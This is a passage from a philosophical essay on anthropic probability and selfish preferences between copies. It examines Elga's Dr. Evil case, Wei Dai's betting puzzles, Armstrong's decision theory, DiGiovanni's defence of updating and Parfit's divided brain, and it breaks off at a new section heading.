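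To defend claim 3, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake up if it lands tails, putting the other into a coma. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in this state of mind either way. If Al trusted his memories, he would wake up relieved that the coin had landed heads. But the coin lands tails nine times out of ten, and the duplicate would then wake up with the same relief and be wrong.

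Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that Elga's treatment of this case is circular, because it can be justified only by assuming indifference from the start. A short calculation supports them. Suppose Al starts with a credence of q that he is Al, however the coin landed. If he then learns what claim 3 describes, his credence in heads becomes

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)),

which is 10 per cent only if q is 1/2. If he had been 90 per cent sure that he was Al, he would now give heads a probability of 1/2. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, similarly compares Elga's reasoning to a mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant sees no reason to switch.

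Elga could say that a confident Al would be right only one time in ten. But this figure gives equal weight to everyone who wakes, whether he is Al or the duplicate, and the critics say Elga needs a further argument for that.

In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects more broadly that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no reason to favour either of two possibilities is different from knowing that they are equally likely. If he is right, Dr. Evil may have no grounds for any exact value of p.

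Dr. Evil's decision can stand despite all three objections, because he surrenders whenever p is greater than s/(L + s). If torture would be 99 times as bad for him as surrendering, any credence above 1 per cent is enough. He needs some credence that he is Dup, but he doesn't need the exact value that Elga's principle gives.

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same state of mind as him and facing torture if it surrendered. He couldn't rule out being one of them by remembering that he had built them, because the brains would seem to remember that too. The Force could respond with more duplicates of its own, and the fate of the Earth would depend on a "brain race".

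Suppose m duplicates suffer for refusing and n brains suffer for surrendering. A selfish agent with even credences then surrenders when mL > nL + s, so each brain cancels out one duplicate. But an evidential copy-altruist with w = 1 surrenders under the same condition even if he is certain that he is Dr. Evil, so giving up self-locating credences would not end the race.

### Wei Dai's two tickets

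Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raised two problems for the 2011 version of Armstrong's theory, which treated selfish agents like average altruists. In one, the incubator creates one person in Room 1 on heads, and one in each of Rooms 1 and 2 on tails. The problem is how much a selfish Beauty should pay for a ticket worth $1 on heads if she learns that she is in Room 1.

Stuart_Armstrong answered that it depends on whether she keeps an earlier commitment. Before she learns her room, she considers the rule "If I'm in Room 1, buy at x". On heads she would gain 1 − x. On tails she would have a 50 per cent chance of being in the other room and not paying, so she would lose x/2 on average. She would therefore commit to any price below 2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about the person in Room 2, so on tails she counts the full loss of x and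 will pay only up to 1/2. Armstrong said that learning her room changes her preferences as well as her information, and that others may be able to exploit her if she breaks her commitment.

The 50 per cent chance in this calculation looks like a self-locating credence, which the theory was supposed to do without. Armstrong could call it a rule for averaging the two copies' payoffs. But a selfish agent would need a reason to include the payoff of somebody she doesn't care about, and the natural reason is the chance that she is that person. The two prices, 2/3 and 1/2, also match the credences that a standard halfer and a thirder, respectively, give heads once they know it is Monday.

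Wei Dai's other case involves no copies. Researchers pull a hundred people off the street and toss a coin. They tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the remaining person the opposite. Suppose you are one of the hundred, you are selfish, and you hear "heads". You are then offered a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. It seems obvious that you should pay up to $0.99 for it, but Wei Dai argued that Armstrong's theory implied a limit of $0.50.

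Armstrong replied that an average altruist would pay $0.99. If everyone who hears "heads" buys at price x, 99 people gain 1 − x on heads and one person loses x on tails, and 99(1 − x) − x is positive for any price below 0.99. Wei Dai pointed out that this averages over all hundred people, whereas Beauty arrived at 1/2 in Room 1 by ignoring the person in Room 2. If you do the same here and consider only the people who heard "heads", their average gain is 1 − x on heads and −x on tails, which gives a price of 1/2.

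Armstrong's preliminary answer was that if you restrict the average to those people, you also have to account for how much more likely hearing "heads" is when the coin has landed heads. This works for people off the street. If the researchers choose whom to mislead at random, Alice has a 99 per cent chance of hearing "heads" if the coin lands heads and a 1 per cent chance if it lands tails. Somebody hears "heads" either way, so the coin affects only how likely Alice is to hear it. To make the same correction in Room 1, Beauty would have to say that she was only half as likely to be there on tails as on heads. Her price would then go back up to 2/3, and she would again be using a credence about which copy she is.

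Wei Dai also considered an agent who changes her odds only when her evidence rules out a possible world. If the universe is infinite, everything that can happen does happen somewhere, so somebody has her evidence in every world she considers possible. She would never learn anything that affected her bets.

He thought a better approach to selfishness might be UDASSA, which combines the Universal Distribution with the Absolute Self-Sampling Assumption. It weights an observer's experience at a given moment by the length of the shortest computer program that would pick it out, with each extra bit halving the weight. The program has to describe a world and then locate the observer in it. If all the people who might hear "heads" are about equally easy to locate, the 99 who hear it on heads together have about 99 times the weight of the one who hears it on tails, so a selfish agent pays $0.99. In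 Room 1 there is one observer on heads and one on tails, so the agent pays $0.50.

Wei Dai described UDASSA as closer to SIA and said he still didn't know how to deal with copying or death. For a selfish agent, UDASSA's weights serve the same function as self-locating credences, so his alternative to Armstrong's theory reintroduces those credences under another name.

### The same tickets for a physically selfish agent

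Armstrong later distinguished physical selfishness, which is concern for one particular body. It handles both tickets better than averaging does.

Take Alice first. She exists however the coin lands, and she cares only about her own money. The rule "If I hear 'heads', buy at x" is worth

1/2 × 99/100 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × 1/100 × x

to her, which is positive for any price below 0.99. She has no reason to change her mind when she hears "heads", because that only removes the cases in which she wouldn't have bought the ticket.

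For Room 1, we again call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on tails each is equally likely to be in either room. With probability 1/4 the coin lands heads and Sleeping Beauty is alone in Room 1, and with probability 1/4 it lands tails and she is in Room 1. Otherwise she doesn't exist or is in Room 2, and she neither gains nor loses. The rule is worth (1 − x)/4 − x/4, so she would commit to paying up to 1/2. After she learns she is in Room 1, heads and tails still have equal weight, so the most she would pay is still 1/2.

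| Ticket on heads | Average over everyone | Average over people who might be "me" | Physically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told "Room 1" | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Told "heads", one of a hundred | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A psychologically selfish Beauty can also keep to one price in Room 1, but that price is 2/3. She counts whoever exists on heads as herself, so she is in Room 1 with probability 1/2 on heads and only 1/4 on tails. Her price falls to 1/2 only if she stops caring about the person in Room 2 without allowing for the fact that she might have been that person.

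A physically selfish agent may still need a credence about which body is hers, even though her calculation uses only the ordinary probabilities of events that happen to a particular body and so seems to rescue Armstrong's view that values can replace credences. Beauty doesn't know which body is hers, but she can decide anyway because Snow White's calculation is identical. Dr. Evil's calculation is different from Dup's, so the man reading the message can't use "care only about this body" to decide what to do until he has some opinion about which body it is.

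Another problem is that Sleeping Beauty's price depends on giving weight to the world where only Snow White exists, as if she had been uncertain beforehand whether she would exist. In a footnote, Armstrong doubts whether a "veil of ignorance" can extend to not knowing whether one exists. A thirder has less trouble with this because she already treats Beauty's existence as evidence for tails.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai considers two ways to build a selfish agent. Its goals could contain a detailed description of the individual it is to care about, which would make it resemble a physically selfish agent who knew her own body. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anybody who hadn't made the same observation. The second design is close to Armstrong's account of Room 1, where Beauty stops caring about the person in Room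 2. Wei Dai notes that humans can't start out with the first design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) rejects the view that an evidential reasoner shouldn't update on her own existence. Many people hold this view because evidential thirders double count when copies share their winnings.

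DiGiovanni begins with the Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty has nothing to update on yet, and she sees that taking both the Sunday bet and the waking bet would lose money for certain. If she can commit herself then, she commits to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is likely and judges the waking bet to be a good one. DiGiovanni sees no reason why her view on Sunday should make her refuse it. That view gave equal weight to the world in which the coin landed the other way, but that world doesn't exist.

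He compares this to counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you much more, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. Someone who can commit in advance should agree to pay, but someone who learns about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails may not have the same reason to pay. He also cites Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality", on which what you should do now doesn't depend on honouring your earlier selves' commitments.

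This argument applies especially well to the people in the incubator. If someone tells them that they would have committed to a different price before the coin toss, they can reply that they did not exist then.

DiGiovanni's other main argument is that beliefs shouldn't depend on preferences. The charge of double counting applies only to an evidential reasoner who cares about the people in her position. If double counting were a reason not to update, she would have to change her opinion about the coin whenever her selfishness or her confidence in evidential decision theory changed. He can't think of any other subject on which we form beliefs this way. He also asks whether someone whose whole life consisted of one decision, with no chance of repeated bets, should have no beliefs.

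Refusing to update can even lead a selfish agent into bad bets. In an example that DiGiovanni adapts from Carlsmith, ten people enter a room with their eyes closed. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts a red jacket on only the person he picked, and if it lands tails, he puts one on all ten. Each person in a red jacket can then accept a bet that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails.

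A selfish agent opens her eyes and sees that her jacket is red. If she updates only by ruling out worlds, she learns nothing from this, since somebody was going to have a red jacket anyway. She still assigns heads a probability of 1/2, so she accepts the bet for any C above 0. But before the toss, her chance of winning was 1/2 × 1/10 and her chance of losing was 1/2, so the bet was worth taking only if C was above 9. If C is 5, a policy of accepting loses her 20 cents on average.

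A selfish person who does update assigns heads a credence of 1/11. She accepts when (1 + C)/11 > 10/11, so again when C is above 9. With this credence, she follows the policy she would have chosen in advance, as Manfred's selfish deciders did with theirs. The example shows that a selfish agent can't always replace a credence about her own position with the probability that somebody is in that position. It doesn't show that Beauty should update on existing, because nobody in it is a physical copy and all ten people existed before the toss.

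DiGiovanni also gives a positive argument for updating on existence. He treats the probability that a world w would give you your present evidence as the product of two factors:

P(you exist | w) × (observers in w with your evidence) / (all observers in w).

If you take your existence for granted in every world, the first factor is always 1 and you reason like a halfer with a wide reference class. If you think you were more likely to exist in a world with more observers, the total number of observers cancels out and you reason like a thirder. In the incubator, everyone has the same evidence, so the second factor is 1 on both heads and tails. Halfers and thirders then disagree only about whether you were twice as likely to exist on tails.

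### Objections to DiGiovanni

One reader compared double counting to combining two recipes for purple paint. One recipe adds red before blue and the other adds it after. Either works alone, but combining them would add the red twice. The reader thought SIA and evidential decision theory were like these recipes and shouldn't be combined. DiGiovanni replied that the two theories aren't recipes for the same thing, since SIA is about what to believe and evidential decision theory is about what to do. He also said he isn't trying to match the odds that looked best in advance.

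The reader's objection is hard to answer if the copies share their winnings and Beauty wants the best plan for all of them. But it fails if Beauty is selfish, because her copy's winnings are worth nothing to her, so she never adds the second portion of red.

The same reader complained that DiGiovanni's positive argument simply assumes that you are equally likely to be any observer in your world. One could say instead that you were always going to be the person you are. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this alternative has some merit and claims only that his own assumption is plausible. His argument therefore does more to explain what updaters believe than to show that everyone should agree with them. Critics of Elga's indifference principle would object to the same assumption.

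Wei Dai replied that an agent who expects her later selves to act against her present wishes has a reason to make herself updateless and to give up indexical values, and that most agents in the universe might descend from agents who had done this. He found it odd that a correct way of forming beliefs would be one that almost nobody used, though he allowed that it might be correct for the few who still had indexical values. DiGiovanni answered that those other agents don't update because their predecessors committed them not to, and that he is under no such commitment.

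Wei Dai then asked what would stop him from acting as though his fifteen-year-old self had made the commitment, if the boy had failed to make it only because he had never heard of the idea. DiGiovanni said this would be correcting a mistake from somebody else's point of view. His answer is reasonable for an agent who knows what she wants now, but less helpful to someone still deciding whether to be selfish, which was Wei Dai's real concern.

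DiGiovanni defends his general approach in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026). He thinks a strong intuition about what to choose in some case can help us discover reasons, but is not itself a reason. He imagines a friend who plays a casino game because playing "just seemed super intuitive", and who then adjusts his probabilities until the game looks profitable. DiGiovanni thinks someone who gives heads a credence of 1/2 only because this prevents a sure loss makes a similar mistake. Intuitions about what to choose might still be evidence of reasons we can't yet put into words, but he thinks this evidence is weak where we get little feedback on whether our intuitions are right.

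If we accept this, we can't reject indifference just because a brain race sounds absurd. We also can't reject Armstrong's 2011 theory just because $0.50 sounds too low for a ticket on heads when 99 people in a hundred have heard the truth. But Wei Dai's hundred-person case meets the stricter standard, because there is an independent reason for the higher price. Each person is 99 times as likely to hear "heads" if it is true as if it is false.

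Armstrong objects more directly to the whole position. In his post *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, he argues that every theory of anthropic probability has unacceptable consequences. Under SIA, you can be certain that your credence will later move in a particular direction, as when Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Under SSA, your decisions can change the probability of past events. He concludes that anthropic probability isn't a coherent concept.

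Predictable changes of this kind are a real objection to a theory about coins, but they are harder to avoid in beliefs about who or when you are. On Sunday, Beauty is certain what day it is, and she knows that she won't be when she wakes. Before the message, Dr. Evil is certain that he is Dr. Evil, and if he foresees the duplication, he can expect to lose that certainty. Someone who gives up anthropic probabilities to escape the paradoxes still has to tell a selfish Dr. Evil how to weigh s against L.

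## The case that selfishness between copies is unstable

Dr. Evil has to weigh what he would lose by surrendering against the risk of torture because he cares only about himself and can't tell which of two men he is. Someone who foresaw the copying might not want to leave her successors in that position. Several writers think that if she could choose her preferences beforehand, she would make the copies care about each other, even if she had only ever cared about herself. Armstrong says in a footnote that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

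### One unit for me or two for the other copy

In a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai imagines an egoist who is about to split into two copies. After the split, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the split, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units for the other. But that copy will also be an egoist, so it will choose the one unit for itself.

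Suppose the egoist cares equally about her two successors and gives each a weight of 1/2.

| What the chooser does | Chooser gets | Other copy gets | Value to the earlier egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one unit | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gives two units | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Leaving her successors selfish costs her half a unit in expectation, so she would pay up to that much to change them. (She can treat the 1/2 as a share of her concern or as her chance of becoming each copy. The result is the same.)

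A selfish chooser keeps the unit whether she reasons causally or evidentially. The other copy has nothing to decide, so the chooser's act is no evidence about anyone else's, and she compares getting 1 unit with getting 0. If she gave her copy's payoff a weight of w, she would give the two units away when w > 1/2. If the gift were worth b units instead of two, the earlier egoist would want her to make it whenever b > 1, but she would make it only when wb > 1. These conditions match for every b only if w = 1, so an egoist who doesn't know what choices her successors will face should make them full copy-altruists.

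A selfish agent may not need to change her preferences if both copies face the same choice. Each copy then either keeps one unit or gives the other copy two, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish evidential reasoners both give and get two units each, while selfish causal reasoners both keep and get one each. For an evidential reasoner, the case for changing her preferences therefore depends on one-sided choices like Wei Dai's.

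Evidential and causal reasoners also abandon the earlier plan at different times. After the copying, but before either copy knows who will get the choice, a selfish evidential copy expects 1/2 × 2 = 1 unit if both adopt a rule of giving and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 if both adopt a rule of keeping. She therefore still prefers giving, and changes her mind only when she learns that she is the chooser. A causal copy takes the other's rule as fixed. Her own rule affects her payoff only if she is the chooser, in which case giving would leave her one unit worse off, so she favours keeping as soon as she exists.

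### Parfit's divided brain

Wei Dai's example assumes that an egoist would care about both successors. The best-known argument for this is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived as that person. But the two survivors are different people, so he can't be identical to both, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other.

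Parfit concludes that he is neither survivor, but that dividing is about as good as ordinary survival. His relation to each survivor contains everything that matters in his relation to himself tomorrow. That relation is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. If prudent concern depends on this relation and not on identity, an egoist who divides has as much reason to care about each survivor as an ordinary person has to care about her own future.

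The successors don't have the same relation to each other. Both continue the original's mental life, but neither continues the other's. Parfit's account can therefore justify the egoist's wish for a generous chooser without giving the chooser a prudential reason to be generous. (Parfit himself thought that self-interest has less authority over us than we usually suppose.)

Someone who rejects Parfit's view may still want a generous chooser. Suppose she cares only about whichever successor has her original body, each copy is equally likely to get the choice, and neither can tell which body it has. Her favoured successor gets an expected 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 if the copies would keep and 1/2 × 2 = 1 if they would give, so she loses the same half unit if they are selfish. If the copies could tell which body they had, she would want the duplicate to give and the original to keep, for an expected 3/2,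 so she would want to change only the duplicate's preferences. Only an egoist who thought copying would end her existence, and who cared about neither successor, would have no stake.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai's post considers three agent designs. The first has a fixed description of the individual it cares about, the second narrows its concern with each observation, and the third cares about its own future perceptions, such as a reward signal. In the copying example, the three designs give these results.

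| Design | What the chooser does | Reflectively consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Keeps one unit | No |
| Fixed description | Gives two units, if both copies fit the description | Yes |
| Narrowing with each observation | Keeps one unit after learning that it is the chooser | No |

A design is reflectively consistent if an agent with that design would not want to replace it. Wei Dai tests his designs with counterfactual mugging. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45.

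A perception-based agent who sees heads expects only to lose $10 by paying. A narrowing agent who sees heads no longer cares about anyone who saw tails. Both refuse to pay, although before the toss both would have wanted to make sure they paid. An agent with a fixed description has no such conflict, because it still follows the policy that was best before the toss.

Wei Dai's example of the perception-based design is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises the reward it expects to perceive. A commenter on the post points out that AIXI can't be computed, so none of its hypotheses can describe AIXI itself, and it has no concept of a copy. The copying example therefore fits a perception-based egoist that understands copying better than AIXI.

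The reflectively consistent design avoids conflict only because it doesn't make the copies selfish towards each other. If the description fits both copies, each cares about both. If it fits only the copy in the original body, both serve that copy.

Another commenter suggests that an agent doesn't need a detailed description of itself, because its goals could point to whoever is pursuing them. He compares this to a stored file position, which finds the right data only on the computer where it belongs. This helps explain how a newborn could be selfish without a description of herself in her brain, which Wei Dai found puzzling. But copying her would also copy the pointer, which would then point to a different person in each copy, and the conflict would return.

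### Selfishness and updateless decision theory

Wei Dai returned to the problem in the comments on *SUDT*, a post that presents a simple version of updateless decision theory. He wrote that the theory is incompatible with ordinary selfishness. Each copy of a typical selfish human cares more about itself, whereas both copies of an updateless agent give the same relative weight to copy 1 and copy 2.

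Another reader had already raised a related objection to the post's version of counterfactual mugging. In that version, a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads has landed heads, and you must choose H or T. Choosing H saves the world you are in, while choosing T destroys it. But if the coin had landed tails, a prediction that you would choose T would have saved the world. An updateless agent chooses T because, as judged before the toss, this gives humanity a 99.9 per cent chance of survival. The reader imagined someone who chooses H because he cares only about the world he knows he is in.

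The post's author agreed that someone with those values should choose H, but replied that values are part of the decision problem and a decision theory shouldn't restrict them. The author also saw a difficulty in treating all worlds without you as equally good. If your decision affects whether you exist, you have to assign a utility to not existing, and that utility can change your decision.

This reply works for selfishness between worlds, but not for selfishness between two copies in one world. A utility function over worlds can rank worlds where you exist above worlds where you don't. But two copies in the same world get the same ranking from it, so it can't rank one unit for the chooser above two units for the other copy from one copy's position and below it from the other's. A selfish person can use updateless decision theory once someone has specified which individual she cares about,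 but two copies with the same specification will agree.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they use one fixed utility function throughout and don't discuss indexical preferences. Their result doesn't cover a selfish chooser, because the earlier egoist would evaluate the two options differently.

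### Freezing or rewinding

An agent who discovers that her preferences narrow with each observation can try to stop the process. Wei Dai thinks an AI of this kind would freeze its values by switching to the fixed-description design with its current preferences written in. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish.

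He also considers keeping the inconsistent design, because we might value a way of deciding that isn't too alien to us. He doesn't say which option is right, and he suspects that selfishness may be as hard to understand as altruism.

In the copying example, the outcome depends on when the egoist freezes her values. If she freezes them before the copying, the chooser gives away the two units. If the chooser freezes hers after learning that she is the chooser, she keeps the one unit and makes her selfishness permanent. By rewinding, she would lose that unit and gain nothing she now wants. Her present preferences can therefore give her a reason to freeze, but she would need some other reason to rewind, such as a moral one.

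Freezing wouldn't make the chooser selfish towards her own future copies. If she expects to be copied again, she has the same reason as the original egoist to make her successors care about one another. But she has no reason to include the copy she has just refused to help, or that copy's successors. Repeated copying could therefore produce separate groups whose members are altruistic towards one another and selfish towards everyone else.

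Armstrong made a similar argument in 2014 about a causal reasoner who values all her own future versions but no other copies. Before duplication, she wants the duplicates to cooperate. But if each duplicate inherits her kind of selfishness, it will value only its own future, and the two will be rivals. To make them cooperate, she has to give them a different kind of selfishness. Armstrong suggested that she could do this by valuing all copies equally, by making commitments in advance or by adopting updateless decision theory.

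He compared this with discounting the future. If someone's concern falls by the same percentage for each day of delay, she compares Thursday with Friday in the same way whenever she thinks about them. Under any other pattern, her comparison can change as the days get closer, and she may want to bind her later self. Only some forms of selfishness are stable in this sense, and one of them is very strange. An agent who regards herself at every later moment as a stranger, and doesn't care about strangers, will probably die soon. By her own standards that isn't a problem, and she has no reason to change her successors.

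### Christiano's two cities

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, imagines undergoing this change of preference himself. At 7 a.m. he is duplicated, and his copies go to two different cities. A bell will ring at 8 a.m. in only one of the cities. Until 8 a.m., neither copy minds which of them will stub his toe. When a copy hears the bell, he suddenly cares much more about the Paul in the city with the bell.

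One could say that each copy cared only about himself all along and didn't know which copy he was. Christiano replies that before the copying, the person knew there would be two of him and cared about both, and that some time between then and the bell, he came to care about only one. One could also say that the person always cared about "the real me" and that this phrase changed its meaning, but Christiano thinks this is only a difference in wording.

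Christiano presents this pattern as a fact about himself that he expects many people to share, and he doesn't think rationality requires it. The pattern also depends on what is at stake. If he wants money only to improve the world, either copy would happily pay $1 so that the other could have $2, before or after the bell. Wei Dai's example has the same stakes, but here the copies don't conflict because their goal is impersonal.

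He compares the selfish case to a creature whose goals change every midnight. It wants to create beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday. On Monday, the creature has good reason to prevent the change if it can. But on Tuesday, the creature isn't irrational to pursue joy, and it has no special reason to restore its Monday goals.

In reply to Wei Dai, Christiano said you would want to resolve, if you could, to keep caring about your copies after learning which one you are. He was less keen on undoing past changes, although he thought other decision-theoretic or moral arguments could restore much of the lost altruism. He also doubted that preventing such changes in general was worth more than a small sacrifice, because an agent's relations with her past and future copies are complicated.

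A commenter argued that fixing the copies' values adds less than it seems to. If two copies can both gain by helping each other, evidential reasoners can already do so through their linked decisions. Fixing their values mainly adds one-way help, from copies that happen to be well placed to give it to copies that would benefit. An earlier self who arranges this has to decide how to compare the copies' welfare, and some copies will predictably lose. In Wei Dai's example, the chooser loses one unit and gets nothing back.

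Another reader thought that if Monday's and Tuesday's creatures are separate agents, setting Tuesday's goals begins to look like brainwashing. The worry is fair for an agent who already exists and has her own goals. It is less clear that the egoist wrongs her successors by choosing their preferences before they exist, since their preferences would come from her either way.

### Replies on behalf of the selfish copy

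Suppose the egoist could have changed her successors but didn't. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that an earlier self's wishes have no authority over a later self. He treats you now and you later as different decision-makers, who may need to coordinate as two people would. If your earlier self can bind your later self, it should. But merely intending that your later self will do something doesn't bind it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

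Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, provides a philosophical basis for this by applying the requirements of rationality to persons at single moments rather than to an agent over time. On this view, if the egoist couldn't change her successors, nobody in Wei Dai's example made a mistake. She wanted the chooser to give, but the chooser had different preferences and chose to keep.

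One might object that we often carry out resolutions when we no longer feel like it. DiGiovanni answers that the earlier effort usually changes what the later self wants. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to go than to turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. A chooser might likewise give away the two units because she would feel guilty about breaking her earlier resolution. But guilt would then be one of her payoffs, so she would no longer be choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0.

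The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent could rationally pick it from all the available plans, and rationally implementable if she could rationally carry out each step when she came to it. Before the copying, an egoist could rationally choose the plan "Whoever gets the choice gives", but selfish copies could not rationally carry it out. One principle Schwarz discusses is that every choosable plan is implementable, provided the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between steps. If we apply this principle to people whose preferences change, it implies that the selfish copies are irrational. But we don't normally call two people irrational because they want different things, and a defender of selfish copies will say the same about one person before and after copying.

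Selfish copies don't violate Armstrong's own consistency principle either, because it applies only to copies who share the earlier agent's preferences. His claim that selfishness is unstable concerns what agents would do if they could rewrite their preferences. An agent who can't rewrite them may remain selfish without violating the principle.

Even an agent with that power might not use it. Commenters on *SUDT* suggested that she might value being selfish or be too lazy to change. One of them doubted that she could coherently want copy A to care only about A and copy B to care only about B, since she would want both copies to care about whatever she cared about in the world. Another thought she might want each successor to be free to follow its own preferences. That preference is coherent if she values such freedom in itself, but in Wei Dai's example she loses half a unit by allowing it.

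Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an artificial general intelligence might want to change its own goals to cooperate and bargain better. But selfish copies might also avoid the loss by making a contract, without changing their goals. If they can meet before either knows who will be the chooser, each expects 1 from an enforceable agreement to give and only 1/2 without it. Even causal reasoners would sign, because neither gets the other's promise without making her own. The contract must be enforceable, since the chooser will want to break it, and the copies must sign it before the chooser learns her role.

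Copies in the incubator can't make any of these arrangements, because they have no earlier self and no chance to meet before the machine creates them. We could imagine a planner who cared about both people, but a selfish copy would ask why that planner's concern should matter to her. She has a reason to make any future duplicates of herself care about one another, but that reason doesn't apply to the stranger in the next room.

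## Whether values and probabilities can be told apart

Someone created by the incubator who pays up to 2/3 for the coupon may be selfish and have a credence of 2/3 in tails. Or she may care about the copies' total winnings, give tails a probability of 1/2, and count both copies' purchases if the coin lands tails. At a price of x, the selfish thirder values buying at 2/3 − x and the altruist values it at 1 − 3x/2. The altruist's value is always 3/2 times the thirder's, so they agree on whether to buy at any price. They also agree on any other bet on the coin that pays each copy the same amount, so watching more of these bets wouldn't help us tell them apart. Armstrong thinks the altruist's values make the thirder's credence unnecessary. A thirder can reply that the altruist has only moved the same factor of 2 from her probabilities to her utilities.

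### Probability times utility

This problem also arises without copies. In expected utility theory, the value of an act is the sum, over all states s of the world, of

P(s) × u(what the act yields in s, s).

If we double the probability of one state, halve all the utilities in it and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent ranks her options as before. We can therefore infer only the product of probability and utility from her choices, unless we know how a gain in one state compares in value with a gain in another.

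Karni, Schmeidler and Vind wrote about this in 1983, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated it in 1990 with two currencies. In a simplified version of their example, a trader knows that a dollar will buy 100 yen if it rains and 200 yen if it stays dry. She is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it stays dry. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather, she gives rain a probability of 1/2. But she is also indifferent between winning 100 yen if it rains and winning 200 yen if it stays dry. If we assume instead that a yen is worth the same to her in both, she gives rain a probability of 2/3. All her choices are consistent with both assumptions, and so with both probabilities.

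Economists usually assume that a prize has the same value in every state, which is harmless for most bets. With the coupon, the implied credence depends on which prize we mean. Beauty's price of 2/3 implies a credence in tails of 2/3 if a pound in her own hand has constant value, but 1/2 if a pound added to the copies' total does.

Karni and his colleagues proposed finding a person's utilities from what she would choose in hypothetical cases where the probabilities are given. Her actual choices would then reveal her probabilities. This doesn't work well for Beauty, because the given probability could be either the coin's chance of landing tails or her credence in tails on waking. If we tell her that the coin has a 1/3 chance of landing tails, the selfish thirder and the total altruist both lower their price to 1/2, so we can't tell them apart. If we instead tell her to suppose that her credence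 on waking is 1/3, an altruist who follows Armstrong's theory will say that she doesn't use such a credence.

The scale of the utilities does matter for an agent with mixed aims. Armstrong notes that a physically selfish Beauty has half the expected gain of a total altruist, so total altruism moves a mixture's price closer to the thirder's. If we combine each aim in equal parts with psychological selfishness, for which the expected gain from buying at price x is 1/2 − x, the mixture with total altruism pays up to 3/5 and the mixture with physical selfishness only up to 4/7. An observer could use this difference to tell total altruism from physical selfishness, but only if she already knew the other half of the mixture.

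### Is averaging a value or a credence?

A psychologically selfish Beauty pays up to 1/2, the same as an average altruist or a selfish halfer. Her calculation doesn't need a credence of 1/2 in being each copy on tails, because the coupon gives both copies 1 − x. Her price would be the same if she were 90 per cent sure that she was the copy in Room 1, so we can't infer from it which copy she thinks she is.

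To tell values and probabilities apart, we have to give the copies different payoffs, as in Dr. Evil's case. Suppose it is certain that there are two copies, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Each has a button that gives 1 unit to whoever is in Room 1 and takes 2 units from whoever is in Room 2. An altruist never presses it, whether she cares about the total or the average. A selfish copy whose credence in being in Room 1 is r presses it when r > 2(1 − r), which means r > 2/3.

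Now each copy finds a card naming her room, but the printer swaps the two cards in one run out of ten. A selfish copy whose card says "Room 1" raises r from 1/2 to 0.9. She presses the button, since she expects to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the printer swapped the cards in four runs out of ten, r would be 0.6 and she wouldn't press. The altruist ignores the card in both cases.

The selfish copy's weights therefore depend on how reliable a printer is, as a credence would. We could still call them values and say that she cared equally about both rooms before reading the card and nine times as much about Room 1 as Room 2 afterwards. Armstrong gave Wei Dai this kind of answer about Room 1 when he said that learning her room changes Beauty's preferences. But if the copy's concern always changes exactly as the rules for updating a probability require, "concern" is just another name for the probability.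 The average altruist's 1/2 doesn't change when she reads the card, so we have good reason to call it a value.

Armstrong models selfishness as an equal mixture of altruism and Anti-Beauty's hostility, but this model doesn't contain a credence of 1/2 in being each copy either. If y₁ is Beauty's own payoff and y₂ is her copy's, the mixture is ½(y₁ + y₂) + ½(y₁ − y₂) = y₁, so the copy's payoff drops out. Beauty would still need to know which room y₁ belonged to before she could decide whether to press the button.

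Armstrong also thinks we should infer a useful concept of personal identity from agents' preferences, rather than derive what they value from a theory of identity. We could then work out whether Beauty counts Snow White as herself. That approach doesn't help the copy with the card, who already knows that she wants everything for herself and only needs to know where she is.

### Trades between copies

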